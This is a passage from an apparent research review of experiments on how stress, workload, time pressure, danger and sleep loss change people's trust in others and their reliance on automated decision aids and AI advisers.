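The best-known evidence for tend-and-befriend is a 2012 experiment by von Dawans and colleagues with 67 men. As Frisch and colleagues describe it, men who had taken the group Trier test trusted their partners more, were more trustworthy and shared more than men in the control group. They did not punish unfair partners any more or less. They also took no more risks in a gamble without a partner, so a greater willingness to take risks does not explain their greater trust.

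Von Dawans and colleagues repeated the design with 94 women in 2019, in another laboratory and with slightly different payoffs. Stressed women were more trustworthy than the control group (d = 0.41) and shared more (d = 0.51). They scored only slightly higher on trust (d = 0.20), and chance could explain that difference. Punishment and risk-taking hardly changed.

Trust was the only prosocial measure that did not clearly change in this experiment, though people sometimes cite the experiment as evidence that stress makes women more trusting. It does not rule out an effect on women's trust either, because with 44 stressed women and 50 controls, the data are compatible with anything from a small fall (a d of about −0.2) to a sizeable rise (about 0.6). The result for trustworthiness is also uncertain. Its p-value was 0.041, and the researchers tested five kinds of behaviour, so the chance that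 at least one p-value would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck was well above 5%.

Von Dawans and colleagues suggest that the women held back from trusting because it is riskier than sharing. A woman who shares knows exactly how much she will lose, but if she trusts, the outcome depends on her partner and she may get nothing back.

Other experiments on generosity also leave the effect of stress on trust unclear. *Social Value Orientation Moderated the Effect of Acute Stress* used the dictator game, in which one person divides money and the other receives a share. Stressed people gave about 37 tokens on average, against 29 in the control group, though the difference was barely significant.

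Stress may make people more selfish when helping takes effort rather than money. In *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour*, 46 stressed men and 45 controls decided whether to exert physical effort to earn rewards for themselves or for somebody else. When the task needed little effort, the stressed men favoured their own rewards more than the controls did. Stress may therefore push different kinds of prosocial choices in different directions.

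The experiments that measured both trust and risk show how rarely the two move together in the way the common summary suggests.

| Experiment | Trust in a person under stress | Risk-taking without a human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Von Dawans and colleagues, men, 2012 | Higher | No clear change |
| von Dawans and colleagues, women, 2019 | No clear change | No clear change |
| FeldmanHall and colleagues | Lower | Higher |
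| Engelmann and colleagues | Lower | Lower |

Only Engelmann and colleagues found that both trust and risk-taking decreased, and they used the threat of pain rather than a standard stress test.

### What the pooled results say

Nitschke, Forbes and Lamm (2022), in *Does stress make us more—or less—prosocial?*, combined 77 effects from 23 experiments that used economic games, with 2,197 participants in total. Stress did not reliably change either prosociality or punishment. The average difference in prosociality between stressed and unstressed people was −0.06 on a scale like Cohen's d. At that size, the average stressed person would be more prosocial than about 48% of unstressed people, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

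An average effect near zero can mean that stress does nothing, or that it makes some people more generous and others less so. Nitschke and colleagues looked for such differences and found that the effect depended somewhat on whether the money went to a person or a charity, and on how complex the decision was. The type of stressor, participants' sex and the delay between the stress and the game did not matter. Because their main average combines trust with sharing and other behaviour, it cannot rule out a specific effect on trust.

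A later review, *The Effects of psychosocial stress on Social and Non-social Decision-making* (Kluwe-Schiavon, 2023), was more positive. It covered 27 studies that used the Trier test and concluded that stress tends to increase cooperation, mainly because people made more altruistic and generous choices. The two reviews partly disagree because they selected different experiments. The later one left out studies that used other stressors, such as cold water, and included decisions with no social element, where the effects depended on sex, timing and how anxious people were to begin with. More generosity also would not mean more trust, and only a handful of experiments, with conflicting results, tested trust itself.

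### Timing, sex, bodily reactions and the partner

Hormones could explain the conflict if different phases of the stress response had opposite effects. Schweda, Faber and colleagues (2019) set out this idea in *The effects of psychosocial stress on intergroup resource allocation*. Noradrenaline, a fast-acting relative of adrenaline, peaks soon after stress begins and may make people hostile, while cortisol peaks about 20 to 30 minutes later and may make them friendlier. If so, people who decide soon after stress begins should trust less than people who decide later.

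The experiments do not test this cleanly. In the 2019 experiment with women, the first decisions came at minutes 12 to 17, before cortisol would normally peak, and the last at minutes 25 to 30, close to the peak. The researchers added the two sets together, so their trust score mixes both phases. Potts and colleagues did vary the delay, and trust was lower overall. Nitschke and colleagues found no effect of delay in their pooled results, which counts against a simple switch from hostility to friendliness, although such a switch would be hard to detect across experiments that differ in many other ways.

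In von Dawans's two experiments, stressed men trusted more, but stressed women did not clearly do so. Sex may explain the difference, but the experiments also took place in different countries, Switzerland for the men and Germany for the women, and used different payoffs. Von Dawans and colleagues advise caution in comparing them and call for experiments that test both sexes under the same conditions. Results from other studies conflict. Nickels and colleagues (2017) found that stress made men more selfish and women more generous, whereas Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that men gave more as their cortisol rose and women did not.

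Differences in bodily reactions are another possible explanation, since the same mock interview barely affects some people and alarms others. Schweda and colleagues tested this with 202 people, who played a game in groups of three against a group with opposing political views. Players could keep their money, put it into a pool that benefited their own group, or put it into a second pool that benefited their group equally and also took money from the opponents.

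Stress did not change how people divided their money. The data were about 8.5 times as likely if stress had no effect as if it had one. However, people in the sample whose heart rate rose more gave less to the friendly pool and more to the hostile one. Cortisol on its own was unrelated to their choices, and so was an enzyme in saliva that the researchers had used, along with heart rate, as a sign of noradrenaline. If noradrenaline causes hostility, the enzyme should have shown the same pattern as heart rate.

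Such findings also don't establish cause and effect, because experimenters can choose who gives a speech but not how much each person's heart rate rises. People who react strongly may differ from others in temperament, health or past experience, and any of these could affect how they treat strangers.

How stress affects trust may depend most on who the partner is. Oswald and colleagues had 121 young adults take the group Trier test and then play games with peers who had not taken the test and with members of the jury that had just judged them. In four rounds of the trust game, participants trusted peers 2.52 times on average and jury members 2.02 times. They were also fairer to peers, shared more with them and punished them less. This would fit both theories, with people befriending possible allies and turning against whoever caused the stress.

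Every participant in this experiment had been through the stress test, though, so Oswald and colleagues could not tell whether stress made people friendlier to peers, made them harsher to the jury, or had no effect on either. Unstressed people might also prefer a fellow participant to a stern official in a white coat. People whose heart rate, cortisol or reported stress rose more did not favour peers any more than the rest did, which weakens the case for stress as the cause. Everyone also played with peers first, so the order of play could have affected the results. Oswald and colleagues acknowledge these limits and recommend comparisons with unstressed people and with a friendly panel.

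If stress does turn people against its source, an operator's trust in an automated agent could depend on whether the operator sees it as help in an emergency or as part of the problem, as with a system that keeps sounding false alarms. However, no one has shown that people treat a machine as they treat a judge.

### From strangers to machines

Both theories explain social behaviour under stress by what a partner might do. People befriend others who can return the favour, and they defend themselves against people who may exploit or humiliate them. A decision aid doesn't return favours, and it doesn't exploit or humiliate people. So if stress lowers trust in strangers by making people fear betrayal, there is little reason to expect it to lower trust in a machine in the same way.

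Engelmann's experiment comes closest to testing trust in a machine, since participants also sent money to a computer. They sent less when they expected shocks, which shows that an unpleasant emotion can make people more cautious even without a partner who could betray them. But the computer drew repayments at random, so participants had no skill to judge and nothing to gain from working out when it was likely to be right. This made it more like a lottery than a system that reads scans or flies an aircraft. FeldmanHall and colleagues found that stressed people gambled more when there was no human partner. If people treat machines as gambles, this finding suggests that they would use them more under stress.

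Even if stress reliably changed people's willingness to take risks, we could not predict from that alone whether an operator would rely on an agent more or less. In the trust game, an investor who refuses to trust keeps 24 francs for certain. An operator who rejects an agent's advice has no such safe option, because she still has to do the task. Suppose the agent is right in 90% of cases and she would be right in 75% on her own. A cautious operator who knew these figures would follow the agent. If the figures were reversed, she would work by hand. Stress could also change her estimate of either figure, and the games do not measure that effect.

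Investors in trust games also cannot check on the trustee before sending money, whereas an operator can often open a chart, read a log or repeat a test. A smaller transfer under stress therefore doesn't show whether stress would make someone check more or less.

The experiments by von Dawans's and Oswald's teams also differ from operators' work in how much people know about their partners. Participants had anonymous partners and learned only at the end what those partners had done, so the experiments measured initial trust in strangers. An operator may have worked with the same agent for months and seen it succeed and fail. Stress could change how much weight she gives that record without changing how she would treat a stranger.

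The amounts at stake are also small. Participants in Oswald's experiment earned less than €10 on average from their choices, in addition to a fixed payment of €40. They had no other task while they decided, and a mistake harmed nobody. Testing whether an emergency makes operators distrust an automated agent requires experiments in which stressed people have to work with one.

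## Experiments on stress and reliance on machines

Mollie McGuire and Miroslav Bernkopf's 2023 paper *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation* reports an experiment they ran at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. Stressed participants reported more trust in their AI partners than calm participants did, but there was no clear difference in how often the two groups followed the AIs' advice.

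Other experimenters have studied workload, time pressure or apparent danger rather than stress itself. An emergency usually involves all three as well as stress, but each can change reliance for a different reason.

### A stress test with two AI partners

McGuire and Bernkopf recruited 80 people with an average age of 32, of whom 75 were on active military duty and 63 were men. Closures during the COVID-19 pandemic kept them from reaching their planned sample size.

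Participants tried to work out which of the numbers 1, 2 and 3 came next in a sequence. On each trial they chose a number, saw an AI partner's choice and then gave a final answer. One AI was right 90% of the time and the other 60%, but the experimenters told participants that both were right about 90% of the time. The partner changed every ten trials. After 40 practice trials, participants took either the Trier test or a placebo version of it, and then completed 100 more trials.

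All participants earned 40 cents for each correct answer. Some knew this and saw their earnings on the screen throughout, and McGuire and Bernkopf call them the motivated group. The others did not know about the money while they worked.

The Trier test caused stress. In the last two saliva samples, cortisol was higher in the stressed group than in the placebo group (d = 0.84 and 0.96), and only the stressed group became more anxious. Stressed participants gave both AIs higher trust ratings (Cohen's d works out at about 0.6). Reliance, measured as how often participants switched to the AI's answer when it differed from their own, did not differ significantly between the groups. McGuire and Bernkopf had instead predicted that stress would leave trust unchanged but increase reliance, because stressed people would decide more by intuition.

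At the end, participants also played a trust game with each AI. They invested more in the better AI, but McGuire and Bernkopf report no other effect on the amounts invested. So the fall in trust that Potts and colleagues saw between people did not appear with machines, even in the same kind of game. However, participants had already worked with each AI for 70 trials, so it was no longer unfamiliar to them. The amounts they invested also correlated only weakly (0.10) with how often they had followed the advice.

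Stress seemed to affect reliance only when McGuire and Bernkopf analysed the men separately. Among men who did not know about the money, those under stress followed the better AI less often than calm men did (d = 0.81). Stress made no clear difference among men who did know. Stressed men who knew about the money followed the better AI 27 percentage points more often than the weaker one, compared with 10 points for stressed men who did not know.

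If this result holds up, stress makes people rely too little on a good machine when they have little reason to try hard. But it comes from comparing only 31 men, some stressed and some calm, who did not know about the money. McGuire and Bernkopf also reported men's results separately only where they differed from the whole sample's, which makes a chance finding more likely. The sample included 17 women, too few to test whether women reacted differently.

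### How much reliance was right?

McGuire and Bernkopf point out that men followed the weaker AI in 51% to 60% of disagreements, which is close to its true reliability of 60%. However, following an AI about as often as it is right does not maximize the number of correct answers.

Suppose a participant's first choice is right half the time, her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, and each wrong number is equally likely. The better AI will be right while she is wrong on 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of trials, and wrong while she is right on 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. Both will be wrong, with different numbers, on 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%. So they disagree on 52.5% of trials, and the AI is right in 45 ÷ 52.5 = 86% of those. The same steps give the figures for the weaker AI.

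| Worked example | Better AI | Weaker AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with a disagreement | 52.5% | 60% |
| AI right, of disagreements | 86% | 50% |
| Participant's first choice right, of disagreements | 10% | 33% |
| Neither right, of disagreements | 5% | 17% |

On average, this participant disagrees with the AIs on 56% of trials, the same average that McGuire and Bernkopf report, so the assumptions are at least plausible. She would do best to switch to the AI's answer every time they disagreed, even with the weaker AI, unless she could tell which of her own answers were most likely to be right. Switching in only 51% to 60% of disagreements would then be under-reliance, although it looks like good calibration. In that case, stress could have raised reliance a good deal in this task without doing harm.

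### Money and the time people take

Motivation had clearer effects than stress. Participants who knew about the money trusted the better AI more and rated its reliability more accurately, but their ratings of the weaker AI barely changed.

Having money at stake can also make people reject advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a series of experiments in which participants with money at stake asked for AI advice much less often. When they had advice, they overrode it more often and gave more correct answers, which implies that much of the advice they overrode was wrong. They were also more willing to admit that they did not know, though still less willing than people without AI advice.

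In both cases, money probably made people pay more attention to how good the advice was, so they relied more on a good AI and less on bad advice. An operator who cares about the outcome may therefore react to stress differently from a volunteer with little to gain.

In McGuire and Bernkopf's experiment, motivated participants under stress made the slowest decisions when they rejected the better AI's advice and some of the fastest when they accepted it. McGuire and Bernkopf take the slow rejections as a sign of more careful thought. But final decisions took little more than a second on average, and participants could check the advice only against their own understanding of the pattern. The experiment therefore did not test whether stressed people look up independent evidence before they accept an answer.

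### Workload

An operator with several jobs to do may stop checking the one that a machine is handling. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. Participants did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. They also had to notice any malfunction that the system missed.

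For some participants, the automation caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant automation were noticing far fewer of its failures than people whose automation alternated. Both groups had the same additional tasks, so being busy alone cannot explain the difference.

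When monitoring was their only task, participants noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability changed. Complacency therefore seems to have required both constant reliability and other work. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a later review, concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. Pearson (2016) cites a 2004 experiment by Biros, Daly and Gunsch in which people relied more on automation when their workload was higher.

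Heavy workload may lower trust at the same time. *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk* (Sato, Yamani and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues, also in a flight simulator. Participants used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while a warning system helped them watch a set of gauges. Participants trusted the warning system less when the target needed more frequent correction, although the system was right 70% of the time in both conditions. Karpinsky's team suspected that busy participants had watched the warning system less and so misjudged it.

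Sato and colleagues wondered whether participants had neglected the gauges because doing poorly had no consequences. They repeated the experiment with 40 people and told half of them that poor performance would mean doing the experiment again. This was a bluff, but it raised the group's average rating of perceived risk from 30 to 44 on a scale that runs from 5 to 60. Every participant did an easy and a hard version of the task for 20 minutes each and rated their trust halfway through each.

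| Trust in the warning system's performance | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Told they might have to repeat the experiment | 45.2 | 48.5 |
| Not told this | 46.3 | 42.8 |

There was moderate evidence that the threat changed the effect of workload on trust, with the data 4.6 times as likely if it did as if it did not. Evidence that trust rose with workload within the threatened group alone was weak, at 1.9 to 1. In the other group, the data slightly favoured no change over a fall. Participants rated the workload of the hard version at 51.7 on a scale from 6 to 126, compared with 49.8 for the easy one. The title's claim that trust increases under high workload therefore rests on a small change in trust ratings among people who hardly felt the extra load.

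The threat had no measurable effect on how long participants looked at the gauges or how well they responded to warnings, so any rise in trust did not visibly change their behaviour.

Heavier workloads can also cause stress. In *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, Lin (2017) simulated one person controlling several drones and gave some participants more frequent side tasks. This raised their distress as well as their workload, so stress could partly explain why busy operators rely more on automation.

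### Time pressure

Time pressure has the most consistent link with greater reliance. McGuire and Bernkopf cite a 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller in which people relied more on automation when they had less time. McGuire and Bernkopf therefore set no time limit in their own experiment, since hurried people may follow advice only because they have no time to do anything else.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants assessed pathology cases with AI advice, with and without time pressure. The study measured reliance with a version of weight of advice, which is usually the fraction of the gap between a person's first estimate and the advice that her final estimate closes. The average weight was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. This difference is a little under half of the spread between participants, and if time pressure had no effect, a difference at least this large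 would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

In a hypothetical case, a pathologist first estimates 40 and the AI estimates 60. With a weight of advice of 0.48, her final estimate is 49.6. Under time pressure the weight rises to 0.54, and her final estimate is 50.8. This reduces her error from 10.4 to 9.2 if the true value is 60, but increases it from 9.6 to 10.8 if the true value is 40. An average weight of advice combines both kinds of case, so a rise in it shows that reliance increased, but not whether over-reliance did.

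In *Stuck on Suggestions*, people with more clinical experience gave the AI's advice less weight. So did people who were more confident in their unaided answers, though that link was only borderline significant. Both results roughly fit the trust and self-confidence rule. However, people who felt more confident while using the AI gave its advice more weight, perhaps because its agreement had reassured them.

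Another experiment comes closer to separating good reliance from bad. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice. They had either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and reported higher workload.

Participants can err by accepting wrong advice or by rejecting right advice, and the overall accuracy score does not show which mistake became more common. Suppose 70 of 100 recommendations are right, and an unhurried participant accepts 60 of those and rejects 24 of the 30 wrong ones, for 84 correct decisions. If haste makes her accept 66 right recommendations but reject only 12 wrong ones, her score falls to 78. If it makes her accept only 54 right ones and still reject 24 wrong ones, her score also falls to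 78. The first change is over-reliance and the second is under-reliance.

In this experiment, showing people more of how the automation worked raised their trust in it and helped them use it accurately rather than accept it blindly.

The effect of time pressure may also depend on when it occurs. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI for ambulance crews and emergency dispatchers, draws on two groups of experiments. In one, people who had little time to examine a case before seeing the AI's advice relied on it more. In the other, people who had enough time after receiving the advice evaluated it better and followed it less blindly. A paramedic who sees a recommendation as soon as she reaches a patient could therefore rely on it too much, both because she has not formed her own view and because she has no time to question the advice.

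Stress may also matter more when combined with time pressure, as it did in the experiments that Open Forum describes, though those participants had no AI adviser. McGuire and Bernkopf's participants had no time limit, and the recent experiments on AI advice described above varied time or money instead of using a stress test. Acute stress may therefore change reliance on machines, but only when people also have to hurry.

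### Apparent danger

Some evidence suggests that people rely more on machines when more seems to be at risk. Pearson describes a 2012 experiment by Lyons and Stokes in which people relied more on automation in higher-risk scenarios. Lyons and Stokes did not measure how much participants trusted the automation or the human source of advice, so the result does not show whether trust also rose. Pearson also mentions concerns about their methods.

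In a better-known 2016 experiment by Robinette and colleagues, people followed a robot during a mock emergency evacuation. Critics have objected that participants may not have felt in danger. Someone who suspects a drill may follow the robot because the experimenters seem to want it, or out of curiosity about where it will go, and this behavior would be weak evidence of how frightened people treat machines. Even participants who believed in the emergency may have relied on the robot without trusting it, since a person who cannot see a better way out may follow a guide she doubts.

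Experimenters cannot put volunteers in real danger, so they use milder threats, such as having to repeat a dull task. Sato's participants rated that threat as a risk, but an hour of boredom is much less threatening than a fire. People in real danger may be both more frightened and much more motivated to get the answer right. McGuire and Bernkopf's results for men suggest that motivation could cancel part of the effect of stress.

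### Drivers who trusted less and felt more stressed

Researchers can also measure stress while people work with a machine, instead of causing it beforehand. Neubauer, Gremillion and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Facial Expressions*, did this for the US Army with 19 people in a driving simulator that moved. The drivers followed another vehicle around a circuit while pressing buttons to classify pedestrians. They drove once by hand and four times with automation, for about 12 minutes each time. The automation controlled either speed alone or both speed and steering, and it performed either well or badly. Drivers could choose when to use it.

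A statistical model sorted the drivers into four groups of three to six people by age, personality, attitude to uncertainty, and their initial ratings of trust, stress and workload. Overall, the drivers' trust rose above its starting level with good automation and fell below it with bad automation. Changes in stress varied by group:

- In a group of six who tended to react emotionally to uncertainty, stress rose with any automation. Their trust fell and their workload rose mainly when the automation controlled both speed and steering and did it badly.
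- In a group of three who liked predictability but were willing to give automation a chance, stress fell with any automation. They trusted it more, except when it had full control and drove badly.
- In the other two groups, of six and four, stress did not change significantly.

Neubauer and colleagues write that earlier research tends to link higher trust with lower stress and workload, but they conclude that the relationship is not one-to-one. Their own results also don't show what causes it. Stress may make drivers distrust the automation, or drivers who distrust it may become stressed because they expect it to fail. Bad automation could also cause both, by drifting out of its lane and frightening drivers. The experimenters controlled how well the automation drove but not how stressed the drivers were, so they could not separate these explanations.

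The groups are also too small to support firm claims about types of people. In a group of three, one person's bad session can change the average. And because the model used initial trust and stress to form the groups, later differences between them in trust and stress are partly due to how they were sorted.

### Can trust fall while reliance rises?

Of these conditions, only heavy workload has clearly lowered trust in a machine whose reliability stayed the same, and the attempt to repeat that result did not confirm it. The evidence for increased reliance is strongest for time pressure, followed by workload.

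| Condition | Trust in the machine | Reliance on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Trier test | Higher | No clear change; lower on a good AI among unmotivated men |
| Heavy workload | Lower in Karpinsky's experiment; no overall change in Sato's | Higher; people also miss more failures when automation is steady |
| Time pressure | No direct evidence | Higher; less accurate in one experiment |
| Apparent danger or a penalty | Slightly higher under high workload, on weak evidence | Higher in risky scenarios |

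Both changes are therefore most likely to happen together under heavy workload. If Karpinsky's explanation is right, the same shortage of attention could cause both. An overloaded operator sees less of what the machine does, so she rates it lower, and she has no attention left to check it, so she misses its mistakes. Her self-confidence could also fall, and under the trust and self-confidence rule that alone would make her hand over more of the work.

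The evidence on trust and the evidence on reliance come from different experiments, with different people and tasks. McGuire and Bernkopf, however, measured both in the same people under stress and found that trust rose while reliance stayed about the same.

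## Experiments on sleep loss and automated decision aids

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2011) compared how the same people used a decision aid by day and at night, after more than 20 hours awake. When they were sleepy, participants checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, and fewer of them followed a wrong one. This is the opposite of what we would expect if fatigue made operators rely too much on automation. In a later experiment with the same simulation, however, people who checked more made just as many mistakes as those who checked less.

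### Twenty hours awake with a decision aid

The 32 participants were engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system that normally ran by itself. When a part failed (if a valve leaked, for example), an alarm came on and a clock started. The student had to diagnose the cause and order the matching repair, then control the affected part by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took. If she ordered the wrong repair, she had to keep controlling that part by hand until she found the right one.

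For most of each session, a decision aid displayed a diagnosis as soon as the alarm came on. Half of the students had a more automated version that also dealt with the fault if they confirmed its diagnosis. All of the students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it and disappeared after ten seconds, so the researchers could log which readings each student had looked at.

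Every student worked one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., a week apart. Half did the day session first. Each session had five 40-minute blocks, and students had the aid only in the middle three. The aid diagnosed 36 faults in a row correctly, 18 in each session, then gave a wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session. Sixteen students encountered this failure during the day and the other sixteen at night.

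At night, the students rated their sleepiness at 4.67 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.44 by day, and reacted slightly more slowly.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Time from alarm to first repair order | 19.6 s | 22.7 s |
| Relevant readings opened before that order | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The extra three seconds are weak evidence, because sleepy people do most things more slowly. But the students also left fewer readings unopened, 3% instead of 8%, and slowness does not explain that.

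The last row shows the largest difference, but it comes from only eight mistakes. With 16 people in each group, the true rate of following the wrong diagnosis could be as high as 30% at night or as low as 20% by day. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.04. The order of the sessions may also have affected the result. Students who encountered the failure at night had first used the aid by day, while those who encountered it by day had first used it when they were exhausted, so their first impressions of the aid may have differed.

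Incomplete checking seems to have caused most of the daytime mistakes. According to the logs, the seven students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 61.5% of the relevant readings, while the nine who rejected it had opened all of them. The seven had also checked less and less as the session went on. At night, students checked nearly all the relevant readings.

### Why they checked more, and what it cost

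Reichenbach and colleagues had reasons to expect either result. In an earlier experiment on a similar task, Hockey, Wastell and Sauer (1998) found that people who had lost a night's sleep gathered less information and used less demanding strategies. If the students had done the same with a decision aid, they would have checked it less.

Reichenbach's team suggests that the students knew they were impaired and took extra care to avoid mistakes. They also cite two studies in which sleep deprivation made people less willing to take risks. The students may also have clicked through the readings to keep themselves awake. If so, operators might do the extra checking only when they have little else to do.

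The extra care took effort, and students rated their effort and workload higher at night. As side tasks, they also recorded the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicked on an icon whenever it appeared. By day, they responded to the icon faster with the aid (1,907 milliseconds on average) than without it (2,006 milliseconds). At night, their responses slowed as the session went on, even with the aid, but they recorded carbon dioxide levels about as reliably as by day. This partly fits the compensatory control model, in which people protect their main task at the expense of less important ones.

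A larger problem appeared in the last block, when students had to return to manual control. Those who had used the highly automated version took longer to identify faults at night than by day, and oxygen stayed outside its safe range for longer. Students who had received only diagnoses had no more trouble returning to manual control at night than by day.

While the aid was available, the highly automated version helped sleepy students more than the simpler one did. Students using it identified faults as quickly at night as by day, whereas those with the simpler version were slower at first. But the highly automated version also left sleepy students less able to manage without the aid, possibly because they had spent two hours confirming its actions instead of carrying out the steps themselves.

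The evidence for this trade-off is weaker than the evidence on checking. The p-value was 0.05 for the speed of fault identification and between 0.05 and 0.10 for the oxygen level. Reichenbach and colleagues reported effects of sleep loss that narrowly missed the usual threshold because they could matter in practice.

### Checking more without catching the error

A person who works at 4 a.m. after 20 hours awake is short of sleep and also at a low point in the body's daily rhythm. To study the effect of the daily rhythm alone, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues tested 49 people on the same life-support simulation, some at 5 a.m. and others at 5 p.m. (*Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*). Nobody had to stay up all night, but the 5 a.m. group probably lost some sleep to get to the laboratory on time.

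In the first two blocks, the aid gave the correct diagnosis and management steps for each fault. Ten minutes into the third block, it got both wrong. In the fourth block, participants had to diagnose a fault without the aid. An alarm announced every fault. The experimenters had told participants that the aid could fail and that they should verify its diagnoses.

Before the aid's first failure, the early-morning group checked oxygen and nitrogen levels more often than the afternoon group (d = 0.67). After the failure, the difference shrank to d = 0.29, which chance could explain. The early group also took more diagnostic steps when the diagnosis was wrong than when it had been right, while the afternoon group took the same number both times. This resembles the Berlin result and suggests that the early hour alone can make people more careful. But the evidence on diagnostic steps is weak, because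 the test of whether the two groups responded differently gave a p-value of 0.08.

The early group's extra care did not make its repairs more accurate. Across both groups, the share of correct repairs depended almost entirely on the aid:

| | Aid correct | Aid wrong | No aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs that were correct | 89% | 17% | 66% |
| Time the affected gas was out of range | 85 s | 177 s | 130 s |

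Time of day made no significant difference to either measure. Participants did much better without an aid than with a wrong one, so the difficulty of diagnosis cannot be the only reason for the 17%. The wrong advice probably misled them, though by the fourth block they had also had more practice and knew the aid could fail.

The 17% is a share of repair orders, not people. A participant who first followed the aid and then found the right repair would score 50%, so the 17% can't be compared directly with the 7 of 16 students who followed the wrong diagnosis during the day in Berlin.

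Clegg and colleagues write that closer monitoring helped the early group when the aid first failed. It may have led them to take more diagnostic steps, but they did not reach the right diagnosis more often. One reason may be that the researchers measured monitoring by counting how often people looked at gas levels before the fault occurred. Those levels could reveal that something had gone wrong, which the alarm signaled anyway, but they could not show whether a diagnosis made minutes later was correct.

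Training may also have mattered. Clegg's participants learned the simulation from slides in 30 to 40 minutes and practised for five. The Berlin students trained for four hours and then had to pass a 45-minute test. A person who has not learned which readings go with which fault can open every reading and still accept a wrong diagnosis.

To catch an error, an operator has to look at the evidence and also interpret it correctly:

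share of errors caught = share of wrong recommendations fully checked × share of those checks interpreted correctly

Suppose a rested operator fully checks 70% of wrong recommendations and interprets the evidence correctly in 90% of those checks. She catches 0.70 × 0.90 = 63% of the errors. After a night awake, she checks 90% but interprets the evidence correctly in only 60% of those checks, so she catches 0.90 × 0.60 = 54%. A log of the screens she opened would show more checking, even though she caught fewer errors. The Berlin students seem to have avoided this problem, perhaps because their training taught them what to look for.

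Clegg's participants did a second task at the other time of day, in which they tracked a target, managed fuel, responded to radio messages and watched for changes in lights and gauges. They noticed fewer red lights at 5 a.m. than at 5 p.m. (64% versus 85%), but only when the tracking was difficult. The other measures did not clearly differ. Because the researchers tested several measures, this difference could be due to chance, but it fits an earlier meta-analysis by Wickens and colleagues, in which sleep disruption harmed simple monitoring more than complex tasks.

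A tired operator might therefore respond carefully to an alarm but overlook a problem that triggers no alarm. In both life-support experiments, an alarm signaled every fault, so neither tested whether tired people notice faults that the automation misses.

### A day and night of sonar search

Trained operators may cope with tiredness differently from students. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested 36 active-duty service members trained to look for threats on the seabed. The participants scrolled through sonar images for objects of a given type while an aid circled possible targets. They clicked "accept" or "reject" for each circle. They also marked the objects they found and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5.

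The operators worked four sessions over about 24 hours: at 7 a.m., at 6 p.m., soon after midnight and at 7 the next morning. They could not nap or have caffeine, nicotine or alcohol, and they wore wrist monitors that recorded whether they slept. Each operator did one of the first two sessions without the aid and the other three with it.

| | First aided session | After midnight | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
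| Main targets found | 79.0% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Wrong cues accepted | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Right cues rejected | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Trust in the aid, from 1 to 7 | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |
| Time taken | 103 min | 84 min | 73 min |

By the last session, the operators rated themselves 8 out of 9 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, up from about 4 during the day. They still found nearly four in five of the main targets. But each session contained only five of these, each worth 20 percentage points of an operator's score, so a modest decline could have gone undetected.

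Smith and colleagues call accepting a wrong cue "misuse" and rejecting a right one "disuse", which correspond to over-reliance and under-reliance. The data were about ten times as likely if under-reliance had stayed the same as if it had changed, which is reasonable evidence that it was stable. For over-reliance, the data were almost equally likely either way (a ratio of 1.01 in favour of a change), so the experiment does not show whether it changed, although there is no sign of a rise in the averages.

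Operators' reported trust in the aid fell between the first aided session and the last, and the data were 25 times as likely under a drop in trust as under no change. Their ratings of distrust, such as suspicion that the aid was deceptive, stayed the same, and they did not reject its correct cues more often.

They also became less able to tell their correct identifications from their mistakes. There was moderate evidence that their confidence in false alarms rose, from an average of 2.11 to 2.46, while their confidence in correct identifications stayed at about 3.6. This rise could matter even if hit rates hold steady, because the navy uses confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate or neutralise a suspected threat.

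The design makes it hard to say what caused these changes. Operators did their aided sessions in order of increasing tiredness, so when they were most tired, they had also seen the most mistakes by the aid. Either could have lowered their trust. Smith and colleagues favour fatigue because ratings of familiarity with the aid did not change, but dozens of false cues can lower an operator's trust in an aid without making it feel more familiar. In their conclusion, Smith and colleagues more cautiously attribute the drop to "fatigue and/or use". A comparison group that used the aid three times while rested would help separate the two effects.

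Practice may also explain why the operators worked faster, or they may have wanted to finish. The aid's accuracy is secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether the operators trusted it too much at first or too little by the end.

The experiment also can't show that the aid protected operators from the effects of sleep loss, because no operator did a late session without it. Smith and colleagues had access to the operators only during a short training period and could not run several overnight sessions with each person. When the operators were alert, they found almost the same share of targets with the aid (79.4%) as without it (78.7%). In an earlier experiment by the same group, operators with no aid also maintained their performance over a similar period awake. Smith and colleagues therefore think that expertise and practice explain the steady results better than the aid does.

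### Advice from people

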